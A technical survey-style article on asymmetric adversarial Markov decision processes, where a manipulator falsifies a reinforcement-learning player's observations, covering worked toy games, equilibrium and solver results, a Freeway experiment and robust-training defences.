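# Asymmetric adversarial Markov decision processes: when one agent corrupts what a reinforcement-learning player perceives

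## The model: a player, a manipulator and a false view of the world

An asymmetric adversarial Markov decision process is a decision problem with two parties, a player and a manipulator. The player acts in an environment over many steps and tries to maximise its own utility. The manipulator interferes by changing either what the player observes or how the environment responds. In most of the literature, the player is a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take. The practical concern is that someone with no control over the program may still be able to steer it through its inputs. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from satellite positioning. If the reported position is far enough off, the car can drive into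 a wall even though its planning worked as designed.

"Asymmetric adversarial Markov decision process" is a descriptive term, not the name of a single standard model. Zhang and colleagues call their version, in which the manipulator misreports the state within fixed limits, a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, describe the same interaction as a game of observation-space attacks. For teams of cooperating agents, *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses the term "state-adversarial stochastic game". Names for the two parties also vary. The player may be called the agent, victim, learner or defender, and the manipulator may be called the attacker or adversary.

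### The player on its own

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much. "Markov" means that the next state s′ depends only on the present state s and action a, and not on how the player got there. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Its value in a state is the total discounted reward that the player can expect when it starts there and follows π:

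V(s; π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a corridor with three cells. The player can try to step left or right. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the player stays put. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Under the policy "always go right", the value V of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V is 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. The same calculation gives about 0.857 for the left-hand cell, and no other policy does better. In every finite MDP of this kind, at least one optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

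Often the player cannot see the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), it instead receives an observation o, with a known probability that depends on the true state and perhaps on the last action. Garrido-Merchán's example is a sensor that reports which of two rooms contains an object and is right 85% of the time. If the player starts at even odds, one reading of "left" raises its belief that the object is in the left-hand room to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), about 0.970. Because past readings matter, a good policy is generally history-dependent, meaning that it may use all past observations and actions, whereas a Markovian policy uses only the current observation. In a POMDP the player can compress its history into a belief, a probability for each possible state, without losing anything it needs to act well. This requires the player to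 know how its observations are generated.

### Adding the manipulator

Suppose now that a second party stands between the environment and the player. One step of the interaction runs as follows.

1. The environment is in a true state s, which the manipulator sees.
2. The manipulator draws an observation o from its own rule ν(o | s). It can choose only from the perturbation set B(s), the observations that it is able to show when the true state is s.
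3. The player sees o, does not see s, and chooses an action a by its policy π.
4. The environment moves to a new state with probability p(s′ | s, a). The true state and the action determine this probability; the observation o has no direct effect on it.

This is a perception attack because the manipulator changes what the player observes but not the true state. In an environment attack, the manipulator changes the true state, the transition probabilities or the action that the environment receives. False observations harm the player only where it would have acted differently had it known the truth. In the corridor, going right is best in every cell, so lying about the player's cell does no damage. An environment attack that lowers the chance of a successful step from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the value of the middle cell from 0.976 to 0.5/0.55, about 0.909, and the player can do nothing to prevent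 this.

The player's utility is the expected discounted sum of r, and the manipulator's is the expected discounted sum of another reward, g. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives two typical choices of g. If g = −r, the manipulator wants only to hurt the player, and the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's payoff is the negative of the other's. Alternatively, g equals 1 whenever the player's action matches a target policy that the manipulator has picked, regardless of how this affects the player. This game is general-sum, meaning that the two payoffs can be related in any way, including being identical.

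### A guessing game

The smallest interesting case has two states and one step. The true state is 1 with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3. The manipulator sees the true state and can report either "1" or "2". The player then guesses the state and earns 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The table gives the player's expected payoff for three ways of guessing and three ways of reporting.

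| Player's rule | Truthful reports | Constant lies | Always report "2" | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the report | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Guess the opposite of the report | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Ignore the report, guess 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A naive player, which takes its observations as true, earns 1 against an honest manipulator and 0 against one that always lies. A player that ignores the reports and guesses 2 guarantees itself 2/3 against any manipulator.

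If the game is zero-sum, 2/3 is also its value, because the player can guarantee that much, as shown above, and the manipulator can prevent it from getting more by always reporting "2". The report then carries no information, so the probabilities stay at 1/3 and 2/3, and no way of guessing is right more than two-thirds of the time.

It is also possible to read off what trust costs. Let x be the probability that the player guesses 1 after the report "1", and y the probability that it guesses 1 after the report "2". In state 1 a hostile manipulator sends whichever report makes a guess of 1 less likely, and in state 2 whichever makes it more likely. The player's guaranteed payoff is therefore

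(1/3) min(x, y) + (2/3)(1 − max(x, y)),

and it reaches its maximum of 2/3 at x = y = 0. A player that believes the report half the time and otherwise guesses 2 has x = 1/2 and y = 0. It earns 5/6 from an honest manipulator but can count on only 1/3.

If the manipulator always lies and the player expects it, the player can reverse each report and earn 1. The manipulator does best by making the reports useless. It is a Nash equilibrium for the manipulator to always report "2" and the player to always guess 2, meaning that neither side gains by deviating alone. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove a general version of this link between guarantees and equilibria for finite zero-sum games of false state reports, where the starting distribution is given and strategies may use the full history. In these games, the policies with the best worst case are exactly those that the player can use in some Nash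 equilibrium.

### Why this is not an ordinary Markov game

The standard model of two opponents in a changing environment is the zero-sum Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Both sides see the state and act at the same time, and their actions together determine the rewards and the next state. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that every such game with discounting has a value, and that each side has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state. His theorem does not apply here because its assumptions fail.

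The player acts on the world, while a manipulator who falsifies observations directly changes only what the player perceives. Zhang and colleagues use this difference to distinguish their model from a Markov game, in which the opponent's action can change the true state.

The two sides also know different things, and this difference changes the mathematics more. The manipulator sees the true state and the player does not. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) note in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* that this makes the interaction a one-sided partially observable stochastic game. In the standard form of that game, both sides move simultaneously. To translate their model into it exactly, Kaplowitz and colleagues split every step into two halves. In the first half, the manipulator picks the observation while the player makes a dummy move. In the second, the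 player acts while the manipulator makes a dummy move. Each half-step is discounted by √γ, so a whole step is still discounted by γ. Every pair of strategies then earns the same payoff in both games. The player can no longer rely on Shapley's simple strategy, because it may have to remember what it has seen.

A manipulator who earns 1 whenever the player guesses "1", whatever the true state, wants the same guess as the player in state 1 but not in state 2. Their interests are only partly opposed, so theorems about zero-sum games don't cover this case.

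Finally, it can matter who commits first. In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other side sees it and responds. Garrido-Merchán gives a two-by-two game in which the leader gets 2 when both sides choose simultaneously. If the leader instead commits to choosing between its two actions with a fair coin toss, the other side's replies are equally good for that side, and the leader gets 3.5 on average if the other side picks the reply that favours the leader. McMahan and colleagues make the player the leader: it chooses a defence, and the manipulator picks the best attack on that defence. They point out that the order makes no difference when the manipulator is purely hostile, because the Stackelberg and Nash solutions coincide in a zero-sum game. In general-sum games the two solutions can differ.

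In a zero-sum game, a player loses nothing by announcing a random strategy, but it may do much worse if the opponent sees the resulting move before choosing its own. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) studies decision processes in which an opponent called "nature" sets the probabilities within given limits. In one example, the player can secure 30 if nature sees the player's action before setting the probability, and 150 if nature must set it first, with everything else unchanged.

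### Why it is not a POMDP either

The POMDP is the standard model for a player with a bad sensor. Belaire and colleagues recall that once the manipulator's rule ν is fixed, the player's problem reduces to a POMDP whose observation probabilities are ν. But the manipulator chooses ν, and may choose it in response to the player's policy. Zhang and colleagues and Kaplowitz and colleagues both give this as the reason a POMDP, with its fixed observation probabilities, cannot express the worst case.

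In the guessing game, truthful reporting gives one POMDP and constant lying gives another. A player that knows which one it faces earns 1 in either, but the value of the game is only 2/3. A policy that is optimal against one rule, even the manipulator's best rule, may offer no protection against the others. The manipulator's best rule is to always report "2". Believing the report is then an optimal policy, because the player guesses 2 every time and earns 2/3. The same policy earns nothing if the manipulator switches to lying.

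Treating deceit as noise can also make a player more confident the longer the deceit lasts. If a manipulator makes the two-room sensor read "left" regardless of the truth, a player that still believes the sensor is 85% accurate will assign "left" a probability of 0.85, then 0.970, then 0.995 over three readings, even though the readings carry no information. *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing* (2021) studies this error in a game where the player mistakes attacks on its sensors for random failures and the opponent sees everything. It examines whether the opponent can win from positions where the player believes its own victory is almost certain.

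One can try to repair the POMDP by letting its probabilities range over a set instead of fixing them. Bovy and colleagues show that the resulting model is itself a partially observable stochastic game, and that its value depends on who moves first and on whether nature must keep to its earlier choices.

### Five questions about any attack

Manipulated decision processes vary widely, and a result about one kind often has little bearing on another. Five questions cover most of the important differences.

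1. *Which channel does the manipulator alter?* The main division is between perception and environment. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws it in the same place, and relates attacks on the transitions to robust MDPs, where the player plans for the worst transition probabilities within a given set. Finer lists exist: Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks by whether they alter states, actions, rewards or the model, while McMahan and colleagues distinguish state, observation, action and reward attacks.

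2. *What does the manipulator want?* It may want the player to fail, to behave in a particular way, or even to succeed. The answer decides whether the zero-sum results apply, and whether a player that prepares for the worst case is being prudent or throwing away useful information.

3. *What does the player know?* An aware player knows the manipulator's rule, or at least that manipulation is possible, and takes it into account. Against the same constant liar in the guessing game, a naive player earns 0, a player that merely suspects manipulation and ignores the reports earns 2/3, and a player that knows the rule earns 1.

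4. *Does the manipulation happen in training or in deployment?* *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual aims. An attacker present during training tries to make the agent learn a policy of the attacker's choosing, and an attacker at deployment tries to degrade the performance of a finished one. For a learner the natural measure of harm is regret, the gap between what it earned and what a stated comparison policy would have earned. A learner that trusts a constant liar for 900 rounds of the guessing game earns nothing. Its expected regret is 600 against the policy "always guess 2", and 900 against "guess the opposite of the report", so a regret figure means little until one knows the comparison.

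5. *What limits the manipulator?* The limit may be the set B(s), a budget, the risk of detection, or ignorance. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) includes the attacker's capabilities and knowledge among its headings, and *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls it impractical for an attacker to know the deployed policies completely. Some limit is necessary for the problem to be interesting. Zhang and colleagues observe that it can become trivial if the manipulator may show anything at all, and in the guessing game unrestricted reports are indeed worth nothing to the player. But a limit need not help. Suppose that the manipulator must report state 1 truthfully and is free only in state 2. It can then report "1" every time, and the value of the zero-sum game is still 2/3. The value rises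 only if B(1) and B(2) have no report in common, in which case every report gives the state away and the player earns 1.

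## False state reports within a fixed bound

Much of the theory of perception attacks starts from the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) of Zhang and colleagues. This model, written (S, A, B, R, p, γ), adds perturbation sets B to an ordinary MDP with states S, actions A and rewards R. When the true state is s, the manipulator's rule ν makes the player observe a state ν(s) from B(s), and the player draws its action from π(a | ν(s)). In applications, B(s) usually contains the neighbours of s, such as all positions within a satellite receiver's margin of error.

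The game is zero-sum, and the manipulator knows the player's policy. What a policy π guarantees from state s is therefore its value against the worst rule:

G(s; π) = min over ν of V(s; π, ν).

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the false report depends only on the present true state. They point to attacks on trained neural networks, which typically compute the false input from the current input and the network's frozen parameters, so the same state always produces the same false input. The assumption excludes a manipulator who keeps track of the past, a case they leave to later work.

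### Attacking a fixed policy

Suppose that the player has settled on a Markovian policy π. In state s the manipulator picks a report ŝ from B(s). The player then takes action a with probability π(a | ŝ), and the environment responds to a. The manipulator can average over the player's choice and work out in advance what each report will lead to:

- the next state is s′ with probability p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a);
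- the manipulator's expected reward is r̂(s, ŝ) = −Σₐ π(a | ŝ) r(s, a).

Both quantities depend only on s and ŝ, so the manipulator faces an ordinary MDP in which the reports are its actions and the player is part of the environment. The formulas follow *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022). In the original version, Zhang and colleagues let the manipulator report any state, but penalize reports outside B(s) so heavily that an optimal manipulator never uses one.

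Standard results about MDPs now apply to the attack. In a finite SA-MDP there is always an optimal attack on π, it need not involve any randomness, and the same attack is the worst one from every starting state. The guarantee G satisfies a worst-case version of the Bellman equation, the usual recursion for the value of a policy:

G(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ G(s′) ].

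One can solve the equation for G by starting from any guess, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. This works because the right-hand side is a contraction. Take two guesses that differ by at most d in every state. For any given report, subtracting one right-hand side from the other cancels the rewards and leaves γ times an average of differences, which is at most γd. Taking the minimum over reports cannot widen the gap, because if every number in a list changes by at most γd, so does the smallest. Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most γ, and there is only one solution. With γ = 0.99, 459 rounds are enough to bring the error below one per cent of its initial size.

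The player chooses π(· | ŝ) once for each report and must use it in every true state that could lie behind that report. The maximisation therefore can't be done separately for each state, so putting a maximum over the player's actions into the same equation, as one would in an ordinary MDP, does not work for finding the best policy. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding the best defence is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

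### No memoryless policy need be best from every start

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the conflict with three states in a ring, S₁ → S₂ → S₃ → S₁. The player can stay in its current state or move to the next. It earns 1 for leaving S₁ or for staying in S₂ or S₃, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step totals 100 after discounting. The manipulator may report any state at any time.

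With truthful reports, the best policy is to move on in S₁ and stay in S₂ and S₃, which earns 100 from every start. This policy earns nothing against a manipulator, which reports "S₂" in S₁ so that the player stays, and "S₁" in S₂ and S₃ so that the player moves on. The same tactic works against any deterministic policy that responds differently to two reports, because the manipulator can always trigger the wrong response. That rules out six of the eight deterministic policies. The other two ignore the reports, as do the two random policies at the bottom of the table.

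| Memoryless policy | Guarantee from S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on at "S₁", stay at "S₂" and "S₃" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move on with probability 0.1 at every step | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

No deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin from all three states, whereas in ordinary MDPs a player never needs to randomise.

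Randomising does not settle the matter either. A policy that is best from every start would have to guarantee 100 from S₂ and S₃, since always staying does. To earn 100 there it must stay with certainty, whatever the report. The report may be "S₁", so the policy must also stay at "S₁". But then it always stays, and earns 0 from S₁, where the coin earns 50. Hence no Markovian policy is best from every state. (The coin is only a convenient comparison. Moving on with probability 0.1 has a better guarantee from everywhere.)

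No policy, in the table or outside it, is best from every starting state. Whether "always stay" is better than the coin depends on how likely the player is to start in S₁.

### Memory does not remove the conflict

A player with memory can do much better in the ring. If it knows it starts in S₁, it can move on once and then stay forever, which earns 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 whatever the manipulator reports. A memoryless player cannot follow this plan because it cannot tell the first step from later ones. It cannot guarantee more than about 60.7 from S₁, because a manipulator who always sends the same report forces it to move on with the same probability at every step, and the best such probability is close to 0.1.

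However, the plan is bad from S₃. Here are the rewards for three plans of this kind, all of which ignore the reports and only count steps.

| Plan | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay forever | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Move on once, then stay | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Move on twice, then stay | 99.0 | 0 | 99.0 |

A player that picks one of the three plans at random at the start, and remembers which one it picked, can expect to earn about 66.3 in total from any starting state. No player can guarantee much more than that from every starting state. If the starting state is equally likely to be any of the three and every report is the same, the player remains equally likely to be in each state whatever it does, so it can earn at most 2/3 per step, or 66.7 in total.

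Zhang and colleagues suggested that a richer class of policies, such as history-dependent ones, might restore the idea of a single best policy. In September 2026 Kaplowitz and colleagues used the same ring to prove that it does not. Suppose some policy, with any amount of memory, is best from every starting state. It must then guarantee 100 from S₂ and S₃ and at least 50 from S₁.

1. Start in S₁ with an honest manipulator. The player sees "S₁" again and again. It must at some point move on with positive probability, because otherwise it earns nothing. Call the first such step n.
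2. Up to step n the player has seen only "S₁" and has stayed every time.
3. Now start in S₃, and let the manipulator report "S₁" at every step. The player sees exactly the same history, so it stays until step n and then moves on with positive probability.
4. Moving on from S₃ earns nothing where staying would have earned 1. The policy therefore guarantees less than 100 from S₃, which contradicts the assumption.

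The player remembers only its own actions and the reports, which the manipulator writes. Waiting longer before the first move reduces the loss in S₃ but also reduces the gain in S₁. A player that stays for 100 steps, moves on once and then stays forever earns 36.6 if it starts in S₁, 99.6 if it starts in S₂ and 63.4 if it starts in S₃.

### Fixing the starting distribution

The difficulty disappears if the player knows the probability that the game starts in each state. Each policy's payoff is then a single number, the average over starting states weighted by these probabilities. Without them, a policy has a separate payoff for each starting state, and there may be no policy that is best for all of them.

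Kaplowitz and colleagues first prove that an equilibrium exists when the game lasts for finitely many steps. A plan for the player specifies an action for every history of reports and actions it might see, and a plan for the manipulator specifies a report for every history on its side. Each party has finitely many plans, so one can write the game as a table with a row for each player plan, a column for each manipulator plan and an expected payoff in each cell. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every such table has a value v. The player can guarantee an expected payoff of at least v by choosing its plan at random with the right probabilities, and the manipulator can hold the player to at most v in the same way. Both parties remember everything they have seen and done, so by a theorem of Harold Kuhn they can randomize at each step instead of drawing a whole plan at the start.

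An infinite game can be approximated by one that stops after N steps. If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, leaving out the later steps changes the total discounted reward by at most Mγᴺ/(1 − γ), which shrinks to zero as N grows. A subsequence of the truncated games' equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the infinite game.

The previous section stated that the policies with the best guarantee are exactly those that occur in equilibria. To see why, suppose the player uses any policy with the best possible guarantee and the manipulator uses its equilibrium strategy. The player gets at least v because of its guarantee, and no policy gets more than v against this manipulator, so neither side can gain by deviating. Conversely, every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the player v, and the manipulator cannot lower this by switching strategies, so the player's policy guarantees v.

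The drawback is that the policy is tuned to one starting distribution. In the ring, a player that is certain to start in S₁ should move on once and then stay, while one that is equally likely to start in any state should stay forever. If the player is wrong about the starting distribution, the equilibrium result gives no guarantee. For example, the plan that earns 100 from S₁ earns 0 from S₃.

### What memory is worth to each side

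In the ring the player needs its memory only to count. Kaplowitz and colleagues built another small game in which it matters what each side remembers. The player begins in s₀ and opens with A or B. (A third opening costs 10, so no sensible player uses it.) Opening A leads to s₂ or s₃ with equal probability, and opening B leads to s₁ or s₂. The manipulator then reports a state, and the player ends the game with a second action, whose payoff depends on the true state:

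| True state | Reports allowed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | "s₁" or "s₂" | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| s₂ | "s₂" or "s₃" | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| s₃ | "s₃" or "s₁" | −2 | −2 | 0 |

A player that ignores the report and always finishes with B has an expected payoff of 0, because it wins 2 or loses 2 with equal probability after either opening.

A manipulator without memory must lie about s₂ in the same way after both openings, and the player can exploit this. The player chooses its opening with a fair coin. After opening with A, it finishes with B if the report is "s₂" and with C otherwise. After opening with B, it finishes with B if the report is "s₃" and with A otherwise. It never loses anything in s₁ or s₃. In s₂, whichever report the manipulator sends leads the player to finish with B after exactly one of the two openings, so the player averages 1/2 there. Since s₂ comes up half the time, the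 player earns 1/4 overall. The manipulator can hold it to this amount with a suitable memoryless rule.

A manipulator who remembers the opening does better. After opening A, it reports "s₃" in both possible states, and after opening B, it reports "s₂" in both. The player can no longer use the reports to distinguish the two states, so the best it can do is finish with B and get 0.

A player that forgets its opening can guarantee only 0, even against memoryless manipulators, although Kaplowitz and colleagues present 1/4 as the value of the game when both sides are memoryless. The memoryless policy they list earns 1/4 against the manipulator's best rule, but −1.5 if the manipulator switches to reporting s₂ as "s₃" and s₃ as "s₁". The fall from 1/4 to 0 is better read as what the manipulator gains from memory when the player already has it.

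### Turning the model into a game that a solver can handle

To compute equilibria, Kaplowitz and colleagues translate the SA-MDP into a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, which splits every step in two by giving each state s a dummy copy s̄. The manipulator reports in s, the player acts in s̄, and the environment then transitions with the original probabilities. The player always knows which half of the step it is in.

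Dividing every reward by √γ keeps its discounted value the same as in the original game. Step t of that game becomes half-steps 2t and 2t + 1, and the reward arrives in the later one. Without the division, a discount factor of √γ per half-step would give the reward a weight of (√γ)²ᵗ⁺¹ instead of γᵗ, which is too small by a factor of √γ. If γ is 0.81, for example, the reward of step 1 arrives at half-step 3 with a weight of 0.9³ = 0.729, and dividing by 0.9 restores the original weight of 0.81.

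Because payoffs carry over unchanged, so does any ε-equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain more than ε by deviating.

The solver comes from *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2020), which covers only a subclass of these games because the general problem is intractable. The solver works with the player's belief about the state. Since the manipulator sees the true state, it can choose its best reply to a given player strategy separately for each starting state. The strategy's overall guarantee is therefore the average of its guarantees from those states, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. The value of the game at each belief is the highest of these linear functions, which makes the value convex. In the ring, each row of the table of plans gives one such function, and the starting probabilities determine which row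 is highest.

The solver keeps a lower bound on the value, built from strategies it has found, and an upper bound, built from beliefs it has examined. It repeatedly follows the branch of the game that contributes most to the gap between them, solves a small linear program at each belief along the way, and tightens both bounds. It stops when the bounds are within ε of each other at the starting belief, then extracts a strategy for each side.

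Kaplowitz and colleagues had to extend this method to games in which the legal moves vary from state to state, because B(s) varies with the state. The manipulator's legal moves may depend on the true state, but the player's may depend only on what the player knows, since otherwise the list of legal moves would reveal the state.

### Small games and twelve moves of Freeway

On the four-state game, the solver returned a value within about 10⁻⁸ of the correct answer, 0. Kaplowitz and colleagues then ran it on randomly generated games with four actions per decision, in which the manipulator could report the true state or either of its neighbours. For games up to depth 8, they averaged the running times over five random seeds. They also solved a depth-10 game on one laptop core.

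| Depth | States | Time (seconds) | Explorations of the game tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | under 0.01 | 6 |
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 | 28 |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.48 | 257 |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52.49 | 2,564 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 | 18,000 |

From depth 4 onwards, every two additional steps multiply the solving time by between 18 and 42. The depth-10 game also needed 8.6 gigabytes of memory, which Kaplowitz and colleagues regard as the tighter limit. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game, so an exact method can hardly avoid this growth in time and memory. The theoretical guarantee that the solver will stop also becomes very weak as γ approaches 1. Kaplowitz and colleagues used discount factors close to 1 to imitate short games without discounting, and the solver converged much faster than the guarantee suggests.

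Their largest realistic test is Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. The horizon was twelve decisions of 30 frames each, or about six seconds of play. From the standard opening position, one fixed sequence of moves was optimal whatever appeared on the screen, so false images could do no harm.

They therefore made the starting position uncertain. They ran the game for random lengths of time and searched the resulting positions for two whose screens were similar enough to confuse. The two images were 486.7 apart, within the manipulator's limit of 500, which is about 2.7 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly. The player started in either position with equal probability.

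| Freeway, twelve decisions | Player's expected score |
|---|---|
| No manipulator | 0.857 |
| Both sides have memory | 0.817 |
| Neither side has memory (approximate) | 0.759 |

The player loses 0.098 to manipulation when neither side has memory and only 0.040 when both do. Kaplowitz and colleagues explain that the player can use its history to detect false images. In the four-state game, the manipulator gained from memory. Memory can therefore favor either side, and one has to solve the particular game to find out which.

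Solving the Freeway game took 2.07 seconds, far less than solving the random games of depth 8. Many Freeway positions are equivalent in play, and merging them left the solver with 5,242 groups of histories, compared with 87,375 at depth 8. This speed is encouraging, but it depends on the game having so many equivalent positions. The test also gives little evidence of how vulnerable Freeway players usually are, because the experimenters had to look for a pair of positions that made deception worthwhile.

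Longer games will need approximation. In *Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation*, Hammar and Alpcan approximate solutions to the same class of one-sided games by grouping beliefs together, and they prove guarantees on the approximation quality. With the translation, such methods also apply to SA-MDPs. For players that run on large neural networks, researchers have mostly given up on exact solutions and trained for robustness directly.

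### Several players

Han and colleagues extend the model to teams in their state-adversarial Markov game. The players share one reward, but each has its own manipulator and may see a different false state from its teammates. If the manipulators' rules are fixed and relabel the states one for one, the result is an ordinary Markov game with renamed states, but difficulties arise when the manipulators can adapt.

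Their example has two players, two states and two actions. In s₁ the team earns 1 if both players choose the same action, and in s₂ it earns 1 if they choose different actions. Matching actions always move the team to the other state, and different actions leave it where it is. The manipulators may report either state, and γ is again 0.99. A team that believes its reports earns 100 when they are true and 0 when both manipulators swap the two states. A team that always chooses different actions earns 0 from s₁ and 100 from s₂, while one that chooses at random earns 50 from either. By the same argument as for the ring, no memoryless team policy is best from both states. To guarantee 100 from s₂, the players must choose different actions whatever they see, and that earns them 0 from s₁.

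The usual equilibrium for Markov games, which holds from every state at once, also may not exist here. Han and colleagues show that for any single state, there is always a set of strategies from which no player or manipulator gains by deviating. In an ordinary Markov game, one can combine these strategies into an equilibrium for the whole game. Here, the strategies for one state may require a player to respond to a report in one way while those for another state require the opposite response, and the player cannot tell which state it is in.

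Finite games do have a team policy with the highest worst-case value averaged over a given starting distribution. If the team in the example always starts in s₂, choosing different actions is optimal and guarantees 100. This existence result is weaker than the one for a single player. Von Neumann's theorem applies when a player can coordinate all its random choices. Teammates who see different reports and randomise independently cannot do that, so a team policy with the best guarantee need not be part of any equilibrium.

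## Training a player to withstand false observations

False observations can mislead a player that runs on a neural network in two ways. The network may misread its input, as when a change of a few grey levels makes an image classifier misidentify an object. The policy itself may also be fragile, even if the network reads its input correctly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues demonstrate the second problem in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), using a small grid with traps and a policy stored as a lookup table. The player reaches its target when nobody manipulates its observations, but a manipulator that may report any neighbouring cell as the player's position can make it walk into a trap repeatedly.

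The main defences differ in what they optimise.

| Defence | What training optimises |
|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | Reward, minus a charge for acting differently on similar observations |
| Alternating training | Reward against a manipulator that is itself learning |
| Regret | The loss that manipulation causes, kept as small as possible |
| Pessimism with beliefs | Value in the worst true state that fits the history |

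### Penalising changes of action

A smoothness penalty charges the player in each state s for

max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)),

where D measures how far apart two distributions over actions are. If the player acts identically on everything in B(s), lies make no difference. More generally, as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) recounts, the original SA-MDP paper proved a bound on the loss from manipulation in terms of this inconsistency. The defence is also cheap to deploy, since the finished player needs only one pass through its network per decision.

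However, the penalty depends on how much the action changes, not on how much harm the change does. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a simulated motorway, where players score about 22 without interference. Attacks on a player trained with RADIAL, a smoothness-based defence, changed its action in only 5% of attempts, but its score fell to 4.16. One of the paper's own players changed its action in 60% of attempts and still scored 20.1.

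### Training against a learned manipulator

The best attack on a fixed memoryless policy is the solution of an ordinary MDP (see the previous section), so a second neural network can learn the attack by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues used this result in alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). They hold the player fixed while the manipulator learns to reduce the player's reward, then hold the manipulator fixed while the player learns to withstand the attack, and repeat. When the manipulator is fixed, the player faces a POMDP, so memory can help. Players with a recurrent network were indeed more robust than memoryless ones.

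The learned manipulator was much stronger than earlier attacks, although it needs no access to the player's network. On two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, a strong earlier attack brought the robot nearly to a standstill and cut its reward to less than a tenth of normal. The learned manipulator made the robot run backwards and earn a large negative reward.

ATLA takes a lot of computation because it trains two networks, and it works poorly when observations are images. A later attack, PA-AD, reduces the problem with images by first choosing the action to provoke and then computing a false observation that provokes it. Belaire and colleagues tested a player trained against PA-AD on HalfCheetah. It scored 6,289 without interference but 3,414 under random noise, while their regret-based player fell from 4,426 to 4,387. A manipulator can choose random noise, so the PA-AD-trained player's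 guaranteed score at that noise level is at most 3,414, even if it scores higher against the opponent it trained with.

### Minimising regret

Regret here has a narrower meaning than in the first section. Belaire and colleagues define it as the value of a policy without a manipulator minus the value of the same policy with one. A player that earns nothing in any state has zero regret by this measure, so training has to combine regret with ordinary reward.

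Exact regret does not break down step by step, as learning algorithms require. Belaire and colleagues therefore minimise an approximation:

δ(o) = R(o, π(o)) − min over s in B(o) of R(s, π(o)) + γ E[δ(o′)].

At each step, the player compares the reward its action would earn if the observation o were true with the lowest reward it could earn in any state near o. Training teaches the player to avoid situations in which a small error in perception could greatly reduce its reward. In traffic, for example, it might leave more room around other cars.

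The formula compares only immediate rewards, so it gives little guidance when a mistake lowers the reward only much later. Belaire and colleagues report this weakness in Pong, where points are rare. Under attack, one version of their method scored 14 out of 21, compared with 18.7 to 20 for a rival method, though another version of theirs reached 20.

Belaire and colleagues' second method, A3B, replaces the worst nearby state with a weighted average over nearby states. A state gets more weight if, were it the true state, the observed report would do nearly as much to change the player's action as the most disruptive report available. The player therefore gives less weight to states in which a hostile manipulator could have sent a more disruptive report.

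### Tracking which true states fit the history

None of these calculations rules out a true state because it conflicts with what the player saw earlier. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, make the player keep a set M of all the true states it could be in. Suppose B is symmetric, so that s can produce the report o exactly when o could produce the report s. M then starts as B(o₀), and after each action a the player updates it in two steps:

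- *Propagate.* Replace M by every state that a can reach from some member of M with positive probability.
- *Filter.* When the next report o arrives, keep only the states that are also in B(o).

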